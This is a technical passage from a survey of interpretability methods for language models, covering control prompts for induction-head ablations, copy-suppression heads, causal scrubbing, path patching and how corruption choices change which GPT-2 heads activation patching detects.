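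That effect could have either sign. In the task studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Later heads use the repetition of "John" to determine which name to avoid. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that in a task about the colours of objects, largely the same heads detect the repeated object, and later heads use this to find the colour to copy. A duplicate-token head can also be part of an induction circuit, as in the alternative mechanism Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2. The table specifies "no direct change" because ablating such a head could still lower B's logit through the heads that depend on it.

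Tests on random tokens can miss a duplicate-token head that responds only to certain words. In GPT-2 small, head 10 of layer 0 does not stand out on random sequences, but on web text it attends from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence. Cao and colleagues add a second set of prompts made entirely of names.

### Changing the successor

A head might raise B because the model tends to favour B over D whatever the context. Swapping the two tokens tests this. In `A D C B E F A`, D follows A, so an induction circuit should now favour D, while a fixed preference would still favour B.

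If the two influences add up, one can estimate each from the pair of prompts:

$$\text{context} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{target}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{swapped}}}{2} \qquad \text{fixed} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{target}} + \mathrm{LD}_{\text{swapped}}}{2}$$

Suppose the logit difference between B and D is 5 on the target prompt and −3 on the swapped prompt. The part that follows the context is then 4, and the fixed preference is 1. If ablation changes the logit differences to 1.5 and 0.5, the context part falls to 0.5 and the fixed preference stays at 1, as we would expect from ablating an induction circuit. Shrinking all logits to 60% of their original values would instead give 3 and −1.8, reducing both parts by 40%.

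The swap also moves B closer to the end of the prompt. To largely cancel any preference for recent tokens, one can add prompts such as `C D A B E F A`, in which A and its successor come later, and average over both orders. The swapped prompt can also serve as the corrupted prompt in activation patching.

### Two possible successors

In the prompt `A B C A D F A`, A has had two successors, so an induction circuit could raise the logit of B, D or both. The definition of an induction circuit does not specify which earlier occurrence of A it should use. A researcher who assumed that it always used the latest one might misread a strong preference for B as evidence against induction. Scoring B and D together against C, which never followed A, avoids this assumption.

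Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, directly measured which occurrences of a repeated token a model favours when predicting the next token. Each prompt repeats one token several times, with random tokens in between, and ends with that token. The researchers averaged over 5,000 such prompts per condition so that no position had systematically different tokens. All seven models tested assigned higher probability to the tokens that had followed the repeated one. Mistral favoured late occurrences and Falcon-Mamba early ones, while Gemma's preference depended on the number of repetitions.

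Three of the seven models were state-space or recurrent models, and two of those have no attention heads. All three showed the same behaviour, so passing the behavioural test does not prove that a model uses induction heads.

The token before A can indicate which successor is correct. In `C A B A D C A`, the last two tokens match the first two, so B should come next. A head that matches only single tokens would still raise the logits of both B and D. Bajaj and colleagues put five triplets into long random text. The triplets shared a middle token but had different first and third tokens. When the prompt ended with the first two tokens of one triplet, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and RecurrentGemma usually gave its third token the highest probability. Ablating high-scoring induction heads in the transformers often spread the probability across the other triplets' third tokens. Ablating random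 heads usually had a weaker effect, but removing 50 or 100 of them sometimes also disturbed the predictions considerably.

Oskin's survey also suggests that heads respond more strongly to longer matches. Of the 107 heads he identified in Mistral-7B that responded clearly to a single matching token, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly as the match grew longer. But the heads whose copying best predicted the next token selected the occurrence with the longest match only about half the time, so match length does not fully explain which occurrence a head selects. Two-successor prompts can show how a head selects between occurrences, but an unexpected selection is weak evidence that the head isn't performing induction.

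### Matching the prompts

Length and position are the easiest properties to control. Researchers should replace tokens rather than delete them, because deleting a token shortens the prompt and shifts every later token. The no-repetition example, for instance, replaces the first A with G. The earlier occurrence should also stay at the same position, since its position strongly affects recall in Bajaj and colleagues' results. All prompts should begin with the same start-of-text token so that idle heads can attend to it in every prompt.

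Token frequency needs more care because "random" tokens can be sampled in different ways. Cao and colleagues sample uniformly from most of the vocabulary, which includes many rare tokens. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses the 100 most common English tokens that begin with a space. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) shuffles the tokens of a real document, which roughly preserves the token frequencies of ordinary text and avoids tokens the model hardly saw in training. Any of these methods can work, but using one for target prompts and another for controls would introduce a difference unrelated to repetition. Swapping B and D avoids this problem because both prompts contain the same tokens.

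The starting logit difference is harder to match. A swapped prompt starts near the negative of the target's value, and a no-repetition prompt starts near zero. Only the known-answer and unrelated-task families can normally start where the target does. If target prompts start at about 5, a researcher can collect known pairs like "Barack" and "Obama" and keep those whose logit difference is close to 5. The known-answer and unrelated-task families then check for generic shrinkage, while the others test what the head responds to.

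The model must also do well enough on the control prompts for its accuracy to have room to drop. If it gets 95% of target prompts and 3% of control prompts right, its accuracy can fall by 95 percentage points on the target prompts but only 3 on the control prompts. A small drop on the control prompts is then almost no evidence of specificity. Continuous measures help, but they cannot reveal damage to an ability the model never had.

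Unrelated tasks are especially prone to this, because it is easy to choose one that a small model can't do. They also differ from induction in most ways. Translation may be a closer comparison than arithmetic, because it depends on the context but doesn't require verbatim copying.

Control prompts are most informative when researchers have not used them to choose the heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses sums as its unrelated task and tests heads on them only after selection. If heads had been chosen partly because ablating them did little damage on sums, finding little damage there afterwards would be expected.

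### Copy suppression

A control family changed the interpretation of two heads in GPT-2 small. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or give the true answer, "Apple". Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 favoured the true answer. Increasing these heads' attention to the false word raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. The researchers concluded that the heads suppressed copying of counterfactual statements.

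The heads might instead suppress copying in general. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) defines copy-suppression heads as heads that lower the logit of a token in the context when the model already predicts it confidently. In Ortu and colleagues' prompts, the token to be copied is always false, so we would expect more true answers under either account.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, changed the false word to the true one, which amounts to a changed-successor control. The prompt now stated that Apple developed the iPhone and then called for the same sentence again. Strengthening the heads steadily lowered the share of correct answers, which should not have happened if they suppressed only falsehoods. In GPT-2, the share was below 90% with attention multiplied by 5 and below 70% with attention multiplied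 by 10. Pythia-6.9B also dropped below 70% at a factor of 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

The team also strengthened random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 by factors of up to 10. The model mostly kept copying the false word, so changing attention does not by itself produce true answers. But they ran this comparison on the original prompts. Running it on the prompts that state the fact would help show how much of the harm on those prompts comes from copy suppression and how much from disturbing the model. Even so, the results fit general copy suppression much better than a mechanism that targets falsehoods.

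A second weakness in the original prompts was that the true answer was part of the subject's name in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts and on 23% of the rest. In many of the cases where GPT-2 apparently recovered a fact, it may therefore have copied the answer from the subject's name.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found the same leak in names like "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". The two replications share a co-author. In GPT-2, strengthening the heads made true answers more common than false ones only in the vehicle, computer and internet service categories. They also found that GPT-2 ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts even without the false statement, although Ortu and colleagues had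 said it got all of them right. On the other prompts, suppressing the false word could not be expected to reveal the true one.

When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, GPT-2 gave 2,158 true and 2,171 false answers without intervention. Strengthening the heads cut the false answers to 175 but raised the true ones only to 2,751. The remaining 1,403 answers were neither. This suggests that the heads mainly stop the model from copying, and that the true answer appears only if something else in the model supplies it.

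### Selective damage in Qwen's time arithmetic

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used several families of control prompts at once. He studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates, clock times and facts, with 25 prompts in each family. He set the output of each head to zero and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. A head's selectivity for a family is

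$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \ne \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

where $\Delta_f(h)$ is the damage to family $f$. This is a strict version of the specificity contrast. Subtracting the average damage to the other families could hide severe damage to one of them, but subtracting the maximum cannot. For Mistral's arithmetic, ablating the top five heads did 0.951 nats of damage, a large effect. But it did 0.953 to another family, so the selectivity was −0.002.

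Quirke judged the top five heads cleanly selective in 13 of 18 combinations of model and family. Among these, Qwen's heads for time arithmetic had the largest score. Ablating them lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats on questions about clock times, which divides the probability by about 6.5. On any other family, the drop was at most 0.486 nats, or a factor of about 1.6.

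The leading head, in the first layer, looked like a good candidate for representing the requested operation. Quirke ablated the head, then restored its normal output at the question positions, which repaired 82% of the damage. If that output encoded "add", moving it from an addition question to a subtraction question should have pushed the model towards adding. The log-probability of the addition answer did rise by 1.209 nats.

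But the rise was larger, at 1.338, in the same-computation control, where the source and target prompts require the same operation and differ only in wording or context. The patch therefore has no change of operation to transfer. Other answers also rose, including impossible times and strings in the wrong format, so the patch had apparently moved general information about the source prompt.

The clock-time questions differ from the other prompt families in vocabulary and answer format as well as in the operation. Selective damage to clock-time performance could therefore mean that the head helps the model process that vocabulary or format, rather than that it represents addition. Arithmetic and date prompts are good controls for generic disruption, but testing for a representation of addition requires prompts that keep the format and change the operation.

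In Quirke's same-answer controls, the source prompt requires a different computation with the same answer. If a patch from this prompt has as much effect as one from the original source, the head may be carrying information about the answer rather than the operation. An equivalent induction control would use the head's output from a known-answer prompt that also leads to B.

Another weakness of the selectivity score is that it uses the control families to select the heads, so low damage on those families is partly a product of the selection. Qwen's arithmetic heads, for example, had a selectivity of 0.313, with at most 0.051 nats of damage to other families. But on a wider set of prompts, ablating them reduced exact-match accuracy by 0.092 on arithmetic and by up to 0.100 on the controls, mostly on clock times.

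Quirke's transfer result comes from only 25 prompts with fixed wording, and the comparison between 1.209 and 1.338 has no confidence interval. A head can also contribute to addition without holding a signal that works when moved to another prompt. Quirke checked a related intervention using a signal known to encode a task. The intervention raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite. His patches from addition to subtraction also go into prompts that explicitly specify the opposite operation, so they do not rule out a portable representation of the operation in Qwen.

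## The first causal tests in small attention-only models

In 2022, researchers published the first large set of ablations on induction heads. They ran the ablations on ordinary text and measured the model's loss, which is the negative log-probability of the actual next token. They did not use families of control prompts or a logit difference. Many later controls deal with problems that appeared in these experiments.

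### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning in general, so they needed a measure that did not depend on one kind of prompt. Their in-context learning score compares the loss at two positions in passages of 512 tokens, averaged over many passages:

$$S = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

A model that uses earlier text well predicts the 500th token better than the 50th, so $S$ is negative. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. The choice of 50 and 500 was somewhat arbitrary, but other positions led to the same conclusions.

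An ablation changes the score by $\Delta L_{500} - \Delta L_{50}$, where $\Delta$ is the change in loss at each position. This resembles the specificity contrast, with late tokens as targets and early tokens as controls. If an ablation raises both losses equally, the score stays the same. But the early tokens are an imperfect control because a name can easily recur within the first 50 tokens, and an induction head would help there too.

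### Two ways to remove a head

Olsson and colleagues trained twelve small models with one to six layers and twelve heads per layer. Half of the models had MLP layers and half had only attention. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and computed the losses on 10,000 passages, then repeated this for snapshots of each model throughout training. They ran more than 50,000 ablations in all.

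In a full ablation, every later layer responds to the missing output, and later heads may attend to different positions as a result. To prevent this, Olsson and colleagues used a pattern-preserving ablation for their main results. It takes two runs:

1. Run the intact model and save the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run the model again with one head's output set to zero, and force all heads to use the saved patterns.

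With the attention patterns fixed, later heads attend to the same positions as before, but the vectors they read there no longer include the ablated head's output. The result is easy to interpret in an attention-only model because everything between the input and the logits is then linear except for the normalisation, so the ablation subtracts every term that passes through the head.

In the small attention-only models, the induction heads are in the last layer, so no later attention pattern depends on them and both kinds of ablation give the same result. The choice of ablation matters for previous-token heads, which contribute to induction mainly by changing where a later head attends. A pattern-preserving ablation leaves that contribution in place, so a previous-token head can look dispensable even if the circuit would fail without it.

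Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, measured how large this difference can be. They ablated all three previous-token heads in a two-layer model they had trained on a matching task. Accuracy was 99.85% when they preserved the second layer's attention patterns, but 69.87% when they let the patterns change and preserved the value vectors, which hold the content that the second layer copies. When they ablated the other five first-layer heads, the results were reversed, with 34.27% accuracy with patterns preserved and 99.32% with values preserved. Running both versions therefore shows whether a head affects where later heads attend or what they copy.

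### What happened to the score

Almost all in-context learning in the small attention-only models appeared to come from the induction heads. Ablating these heads greatly reduced in-context learning from the time they formed until the end of training.

Ablating most other heads instead increased in-context learning as the score measures it. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from the context or from its general knowledge of language. If an ablation damages that general knowledge, the context makes more of a difference. Suppose the loss is 3.4 at token 50 and 3.0 at token 500, and removing an unrelated head raises these to 3.7 and 3.1. The gap grows from 0.4 to 0.6, although the model is worse at both positions.

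This comparison is good evidence against generic disruption, because removing a typical head moves the score in the other direction. But the comparison group was all the other heads in the model. A stricter control would use only heads from the same layer whose outputs are about as large as the induction heads'.

There was at least one unexplained exception: in the six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from the others. So a head can pass the behavioural test on random tokens without supporting in-context learning on ordinary text, at least as this score defines it.

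### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

Olsson and colleagues separately rated their evidence for the claim that induction heads account for some in-context learning and the claim that these heads account for most of it.

| Models | Some in-context learning | Most in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
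| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The large models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The team did not ablate the models' heads, partly because the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model. The main evidence was that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together during training, but the team had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model. A common cause could also explain the timing. The models may have been learning to combine heads from different layers, which would make both induction and other mechanisms possible.

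Olsson and colleagues tested this link by changing the architecture. Induction normally requires two layers, but they made it possible in one by letting each head mix the key of the current token with that of the previous one. One-layer models, which had gained little from context, now improved in the same way as deeper models, and two-layer models improved earlier than before. This suggests that access to the previous token is enough to produce the improvement in a small model. The researchers considered the result only weak evidence about large models, where other mechanisms could also contribute.

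The rating is lower for small models with MLPs because ablating a head may disrupt MLP neurons whatever the head's role. Preserving attention patterns does not solve this, because the MLP layers still receive an altered input. Even in attention-only models, the final normalisation can hide the importance of a head when another head does similar work.

### Causal scrubbing

An ablation can show that a model depends on a head, but a hypothesis about a circuit also specifies which information the head uses. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test such hypotheses. A researcher states which parts of the model's computation matter, then replaces each input to a component with the corresponding input from another sequence, chosen so that the hypothesis treats the two as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict about as well as before. If its predictions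 get worse, the replacement has removed information that the hypothesis wrongly left out.

Redwood Research ran causal tests of induction in a small language model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The team inspected attention patterns and identified one previous-token head and two likely induction heads. They evaluated the model only at tokens after which induction tends to predict the next token better than token-pair frequencies do. They did not select passages where induction happened to give the correct answer, because that would have favoured their hypothesis.

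When the researchers ran the two induction heads on an unrelated sequence, and the rest of the model on the original one, the average loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. This increase of 0.053 is the effect that a hypothesis has to account for. If the loss under a hypothesis is $L$, the share it recovers is

$$R = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.053}$$

A value of 0 means the hypothesis does no better than giving the induction heads an unrelated sequence, and 1 means it preserves their full contribution.

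The first hypothesis was the simple circuit, in which each induction head's query comes only from the current token, its key only from the previous-token head, and its value only from the token at the attended position. The team tested each claim separately, then all of them together.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
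| 2. Other first-layer heads contribute through their usual attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 3. Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 4. Previous-token head and three same-token heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 5. As 3, with idealised same-token heads for the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 6. As 5, with exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

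The simple circuit left almost two-thirds of the effect unexplained. In each row, the combined figure is within about two percentage points of the product of the other three. For the first row, $0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.90$ is 0.36. This makes sense if the head needs a good query, key and value at the same time. Moderate errors in each part can then produce a large error in the whole.

Much of the shortfall came from heads the first hypothesis had ignored. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current or previous token regardless of the text. They change each token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads apparently learned to use the changed version. The second hypothesis includes the average effect of these heads but takes the first layer's attention patterns from another sequence, so the induction heads cannot use any information in how those patterns vary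 with the passage.

The third hypothesis lets the queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. For example, "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, the "D" before it can help an induction head find the right earlier occurrence. The improvement from 62% to 76% fits evidence from other models that induction heads often match more than one token.

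Some of the remaining error came from the test procedure. Three first-layer heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token. All copies have the same vector at that stage, so it hardly matters which one the head attends to. But with an attention pattern from another sequence, the head may attend to an unrelated token, which changes its output considerably. Letting these heads and the previous-token head run normally raised the combined figure to 91%.

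That is the best score in the table, but the hypothesis is less informative because it doesn't specify what those four heads compute. The fifth hypothesis is more specific and, for the query, models the three same-token heads as always attending to the current position. The combined score was 86%, so this simple description captures most of what they contribute.

The last refinement accounted for the fact that the previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", the model splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and the head skips back from "ve" to "I". The head also behaves differently around "a", "an", "to" and full stops. The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical and took replacement patterns only from positions of the same type, which brought the score to 89%.

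Causal scrubbing took its replacement values from real text, which avoids some of the artificial damage that zero ablation can cause, although a mixture of inputs from two sequences can still be unlike anything the model normally processes. The team paired each passage with the same replacement sequence in every test, so differences between hypotheses did not come from the choice of replacement. But the experiment had no control prompts without a repeated pattern and did not test heads outside the circuit in the same way. It tested which information the induction heads use when they help prediction, but did not establish that they do nothing else.

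### Redundant heads and clamping during training

Singh and colleagues created a task that a model could solve only by using the context. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. For `A 0 B 1 A`, the correct label is 0. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could not learn a fixed label for each character. Choosing randomly between the two labels in the sequence would give 50% accuracy. A two-layer attention-only model reached 99.99% and also did well on new characters and on pairs of labels that had not occurred together in training.

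All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction-like attention. The researchers measured this as attention to the correct label minus attention to the incorrect one, so that any general tendency to attend to labels cancels out. Head 3 scored highest, but ablating it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Ablating any other single head had almost no effect.

When the team instead disabled every second-layer head except head 3, the model still scored about 98%. Several other heads also performed well alone, and each head's accuracy was closely related to its induction score. Removing one head at a time had almost completely hidden head 3's ability to do the task because the other seven heads together could replace it.

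Singh and colleagues therefore warn against relying only on ablations that remove a component. Keeping one head and disabling its alternatives can reveal such redundancy, but this shows what the head can do without them, which may be more than it contributes in the intact model.

The first layer was also redundant. Three previous-token heads fed several induction heads, with no one-to-one pairing. Ablating the three one at a time suggested that only one mattered much, but keeping only one at a time showed that each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

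The researchers then used clamping to examine how the circuit forms. Clamping means forcing part of the model's computation to take chosen values throughout training while the rest learns as usual. They illustrate the idea with three quantities whose product must reach a target. While all three are small, improving one does little to reduce the loss, so progress is slow at first and then suddenly speeds up. If two are already correct, the third can improve smoothly from the start. A smooth loss curve therefore suggests that the researchers have isolated a single part of the circuit.

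For this experiment, Singh and colleagues focused on a circuit with one induction head. Clamping one first-layer head to perfect previous-token attention barely changed the shape of the loss curve. Supplying the complete output of the first layer shortened the sudden drop from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000. When they also clamped the copying step, the remaining curve was much smoother. The curve was also smooth when they clamped the entire matching process, so that the model only had to learn to copy the label.

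From these results they identified three parts that develop together:

- the first layer finds the previous token and passes it on,
- the induction head matches its query to the right key,
- the induction head copies the label to the output.

Earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy to learn. Singh and colleagues tested the distinction between matching and copying by changing the training data. Adding characters slowed matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. If the additions had made training harder in general, both should have slowed in both cases.

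The researchers also tried an easier method, correcting one part of the circuit in saved snapshots of a normally trained model. The loss then dropped suddenly for both the copying part and the larger combination of parts, so this method did not show that copying could develop smoothly by itself. Clamping is better suited to questions about learning, but ablations are still needed to measure how much a finished model depends on each part.

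### What an average loss can hide

Induction always gives the correct answer in Singh and colleagues' task but often does not in ordinary text, which makes an average loss on ordinary text harder to interpret.

Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening of the first Harry Potter book. When induction heads formed, the model became much better at predicting "leys" in "The Dursleys", because the same name had appeared before. But it became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model now predicted "D" instead. If induction heads cause both changes, ablating them should increase the loss on "leys" and reduce it on "Potter".

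These effects can cancel. Suppose that "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in many prompts and, for simplicity, that only "D" and "Potter" can come next. In the intact model, the logit for "D" is 2 points higher than the logit for "Potter". Ablation reduces this difference to 0, so the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.69 when the next token is "D" and falls from 2.13 to 0.69 when it is "Potter". If "D" is correct in 72% of cases, the average loss stays almost the same, even though the ablation has removed the model's whole preference for repeating the earlier name.

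The logit difference between "D" and "Potter" falls by 2 on every prompt. "D" is always treated as the true token because induction should produce it, even when the text continues with "Potter". A logit difference can therefore measure what a head promotes, whether or not that helps the model.

Causal scrubbing has a related weakness. A false hypothesis may recover all of the average loss if it makes some predictions better and others worse. Comparing the scrubbed and original models token by token would reveal this.

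Olsson and colleagues used one measure that avoids such cancellation. They recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed while induction heads formed and how it changed under an ablation, then took the dot product of the two sets of changes. If the loss on "leys" fell by 1 during training and ablation raises it by 1, the product is −1. If the loss on "Potter" rose by 1 and ablation lowers it by 1, the product is also −1, so the two add together instead of cancelling. For induction heads the total was negative, as one would expect if removing them partly undoes what the model learned in that period.

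However, this measure covers everything the model learned during the period, which may include more than induction. In the six-layer attention-only model, ablating a head that developed later in training and was not an induction head also resembled undoing those earlier changes. The researchers could not explain what this head did. Prompts with a known true token and control token would at least have shown whether it promoted the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

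## GPT-2 small: how the corrupted prompt and the metric change the circuit

The prompts in *Interpretability in the Wild* have a known true token and a known control token. In a typical prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the true token is "Mary", the indirect object, and the control token is "John", the subject.

Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the indirect object was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

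The logit difference between the two names tests induction only indirectly. At the second "John", an induction head should raise the logit of "went", the word that followed the first "John". The logit difference is measured several words later. If disturbing an induction head lowers this difference, later components must be using that head's output to choose between the names.

### Induction heads as pointers

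The circuit has 26 heads. Its main steps are:

1. At the word after the first "John", previous-token heads record that "John" came before it.
2. At the second "John", induction heads attend to that word, while duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" itself. Both signal that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
3. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this signal and steer the name-mover heads away from "John".
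4. The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two negative name movers, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), work against the last step by lowering the logit of the name they attend to. Later work studied both heads for copy suppression. The circuit also includes backup name movers, which take over when the usual ones fail.

The two main induction heads show both prefix matching and copying on random tokens, so they meet the behavioural definition. The researchers replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences that gave a different position for the subject. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the sentences instead had a different name in the same position, the reduction was less than 8% as large. The heads therefore pass on the position where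 the repeated name first appeared and very little about which name it was.

This experiment patched both kinds of head together, so it does not show how much of the signal comes from induction heads. The paper also does not establish how induction heads encode a position, and it notes that this function differs from the one researchers first described for them.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes everything that reads from a head, directly or through later heads. To find which connections matter, the researchers introduced path patching, which changes what one chosen receiver gets from a head. The receiver can be the final logits, or the query, key or value of a later head. The procedure is:

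1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a reference prompt, and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, with the sending head's output taken from the reference prompt and all other heads held at their original outputs. Record what now reaches the receiver.
3. Run it on the original prompt once more, giving the receiver the recorded input and letting everything after it respond as usual.

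The reference prompts keep the sentence but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the signal the circuit depends on is missing. If replacing one connection greatly lowers the logit difference, that connection carried information the model needed.

Working backwards from the logits, the researchers found the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then four S-inhibition heads that affect the name movers' queries. Four heads affect the values of the S-inhibition heads. Two of them attend to the first "John" and the other two to the word after it. The researchers then found two previous-token heads by patching the connections into the keys of this second pair. This last step tests the mechanism of an induction circuit, which attention patterns alone could not have shown.

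The researchers also used the reference prompts for ablations, replacing a head's output with its average over reference prompts with the same template. This preserved the grammar and removed the repetition. An average over the original prompts would have removed the names but kept the information that one of them repeats. Replacing outputs with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output.

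With everything outside the circuit replaced in this way, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads came closer, within 0.1 of the full model. But removing further heads affected the simpler circuit and the model quite differently, because the model still had heads that the circuit lacked. A close match before further heads are removed is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete. The larger circuit was also incomplete, since a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal from both circuit and model left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart.

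### Token replacement and noise

Path patching takes many experiments and a good deal of manual inspection. Zhang and Nanda tested how much of the circuit simpler activation patching would find, and whether the answer depended on the corruption and the measure. They corrupted only the second "John", by one of two methods:

- Token replacement changed it to "Mary", which gives another normal sentence with "John" as the answer.
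- Gaussian noise added random numbers to the token's initial vector, on a scale of three times the standard deviation of such vectors.

They then copied the output of one head at a time, at all positions, from the clean run into the corrupted run. They averaged the effects over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

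| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
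| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Every setting detected induction head 5.5 but missed the other main induction head, and none found more than one of the three name movers. The threshold partly explains such gaps, because a few heads with very large effects increase the standard deviation and make moderate effects harder to detect. A head's absence from the table is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use it.

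Under token replacement, the probability metric detected only one of the two negative name movers. The probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run averaged 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The lower detection threshold was −0.027, two standard deviations (0.015 each) below the mean effect of 0.003. To be detected, a head therefore had to reduce the average probability to below about 0.003 when patched. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was most of the way to zero but not enough to cross the threshold.

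With noise, the probability of "Mary" was 0.13, which left it more room to fall. With three unrelated names, it was only 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither negative head. The logit difference could still detect them because it can fall below zero.

### How noise breaks a working head

When "Mary" replaces the second "John", the duplicate-token heads can match it to the first "Mary", and the rest of the circuit works as usual but produces the other answer. When noise is used instead, the resulting vector may not match any earlier token. Heads in the first layer are especially susceptible to the noise because they read this vector directly.

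On clean prompts, for example, duplicate-token head 0.10 attends from the second "John" to the first, which helps the model find the answer. Under noise, that attention largely disappears. Patching the head's clean output back in lowered the probability of "Mary" enough for the head to count as harmful, which did not happen with token replacement. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise broke the head's normal behaviour, but they describe their evidence as tentative, and it doesn't fully explain why restoring the output made the prediction worse.

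Noise also disrupted attention later in the network. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Token replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the names' roles. Under noise, the name movers put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference under token replacement (a normalised effect of 1.04), but only about half under noise (0.49).

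A patching effect under noise can therefore reflect both the information a head carries and the repair of a mechanism that the noise damaged. There is no simple correction for this. In GPT-2 XL, the effects of MLP layers on factual recall peaked two to five times higher under noise than under token replacement. But for addition and subtraction in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where a suitable token exists, because it keeps the model on ordinary input.

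### A corruption traces only what it changes

Even a natural replacement makes some heads undetectable. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table lists each prompt's names in order. Its last column is inferred from the finding that induction heads pass on a position.

| Names | Answer | What changes | Does the induction heads' signal change? |
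|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary ... John | Mary | nothing (clean prompt) | |
| John, Mary ... Mary | John | the answer and its position | yes |
| Mary, John ... Mary | John | the answer only | no |
| Alice, Bob ... Alice | Bob | the names only | no |
| John, Mary ... Alice | none | whether a name repeats | yes |
| Alice, Bob ... Charlie | none | all of these | yes |

The corruption in the third row changes the correct answer, but the repeated name still comes first. A head that only transmits the repeated name's position should produce nearly the same output on both prompts, so patching it should have almost no effect. A researcher who used only this corruption could wrongly conclude that the induction heads are irrelevant.

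In the reverse case, "Mary, John ... John", the answer is still "Mary", but the repeated name now comes second. The two prompts have similar logit differences, so the gap between them is too small to give a meaningful normalised effect. Inserting the induction heads' output from this prompt into the clean run should still make the name movers attend less to "Mary" and lower the logit difference. The raw drop in logit difference is meaningful without normalisation.

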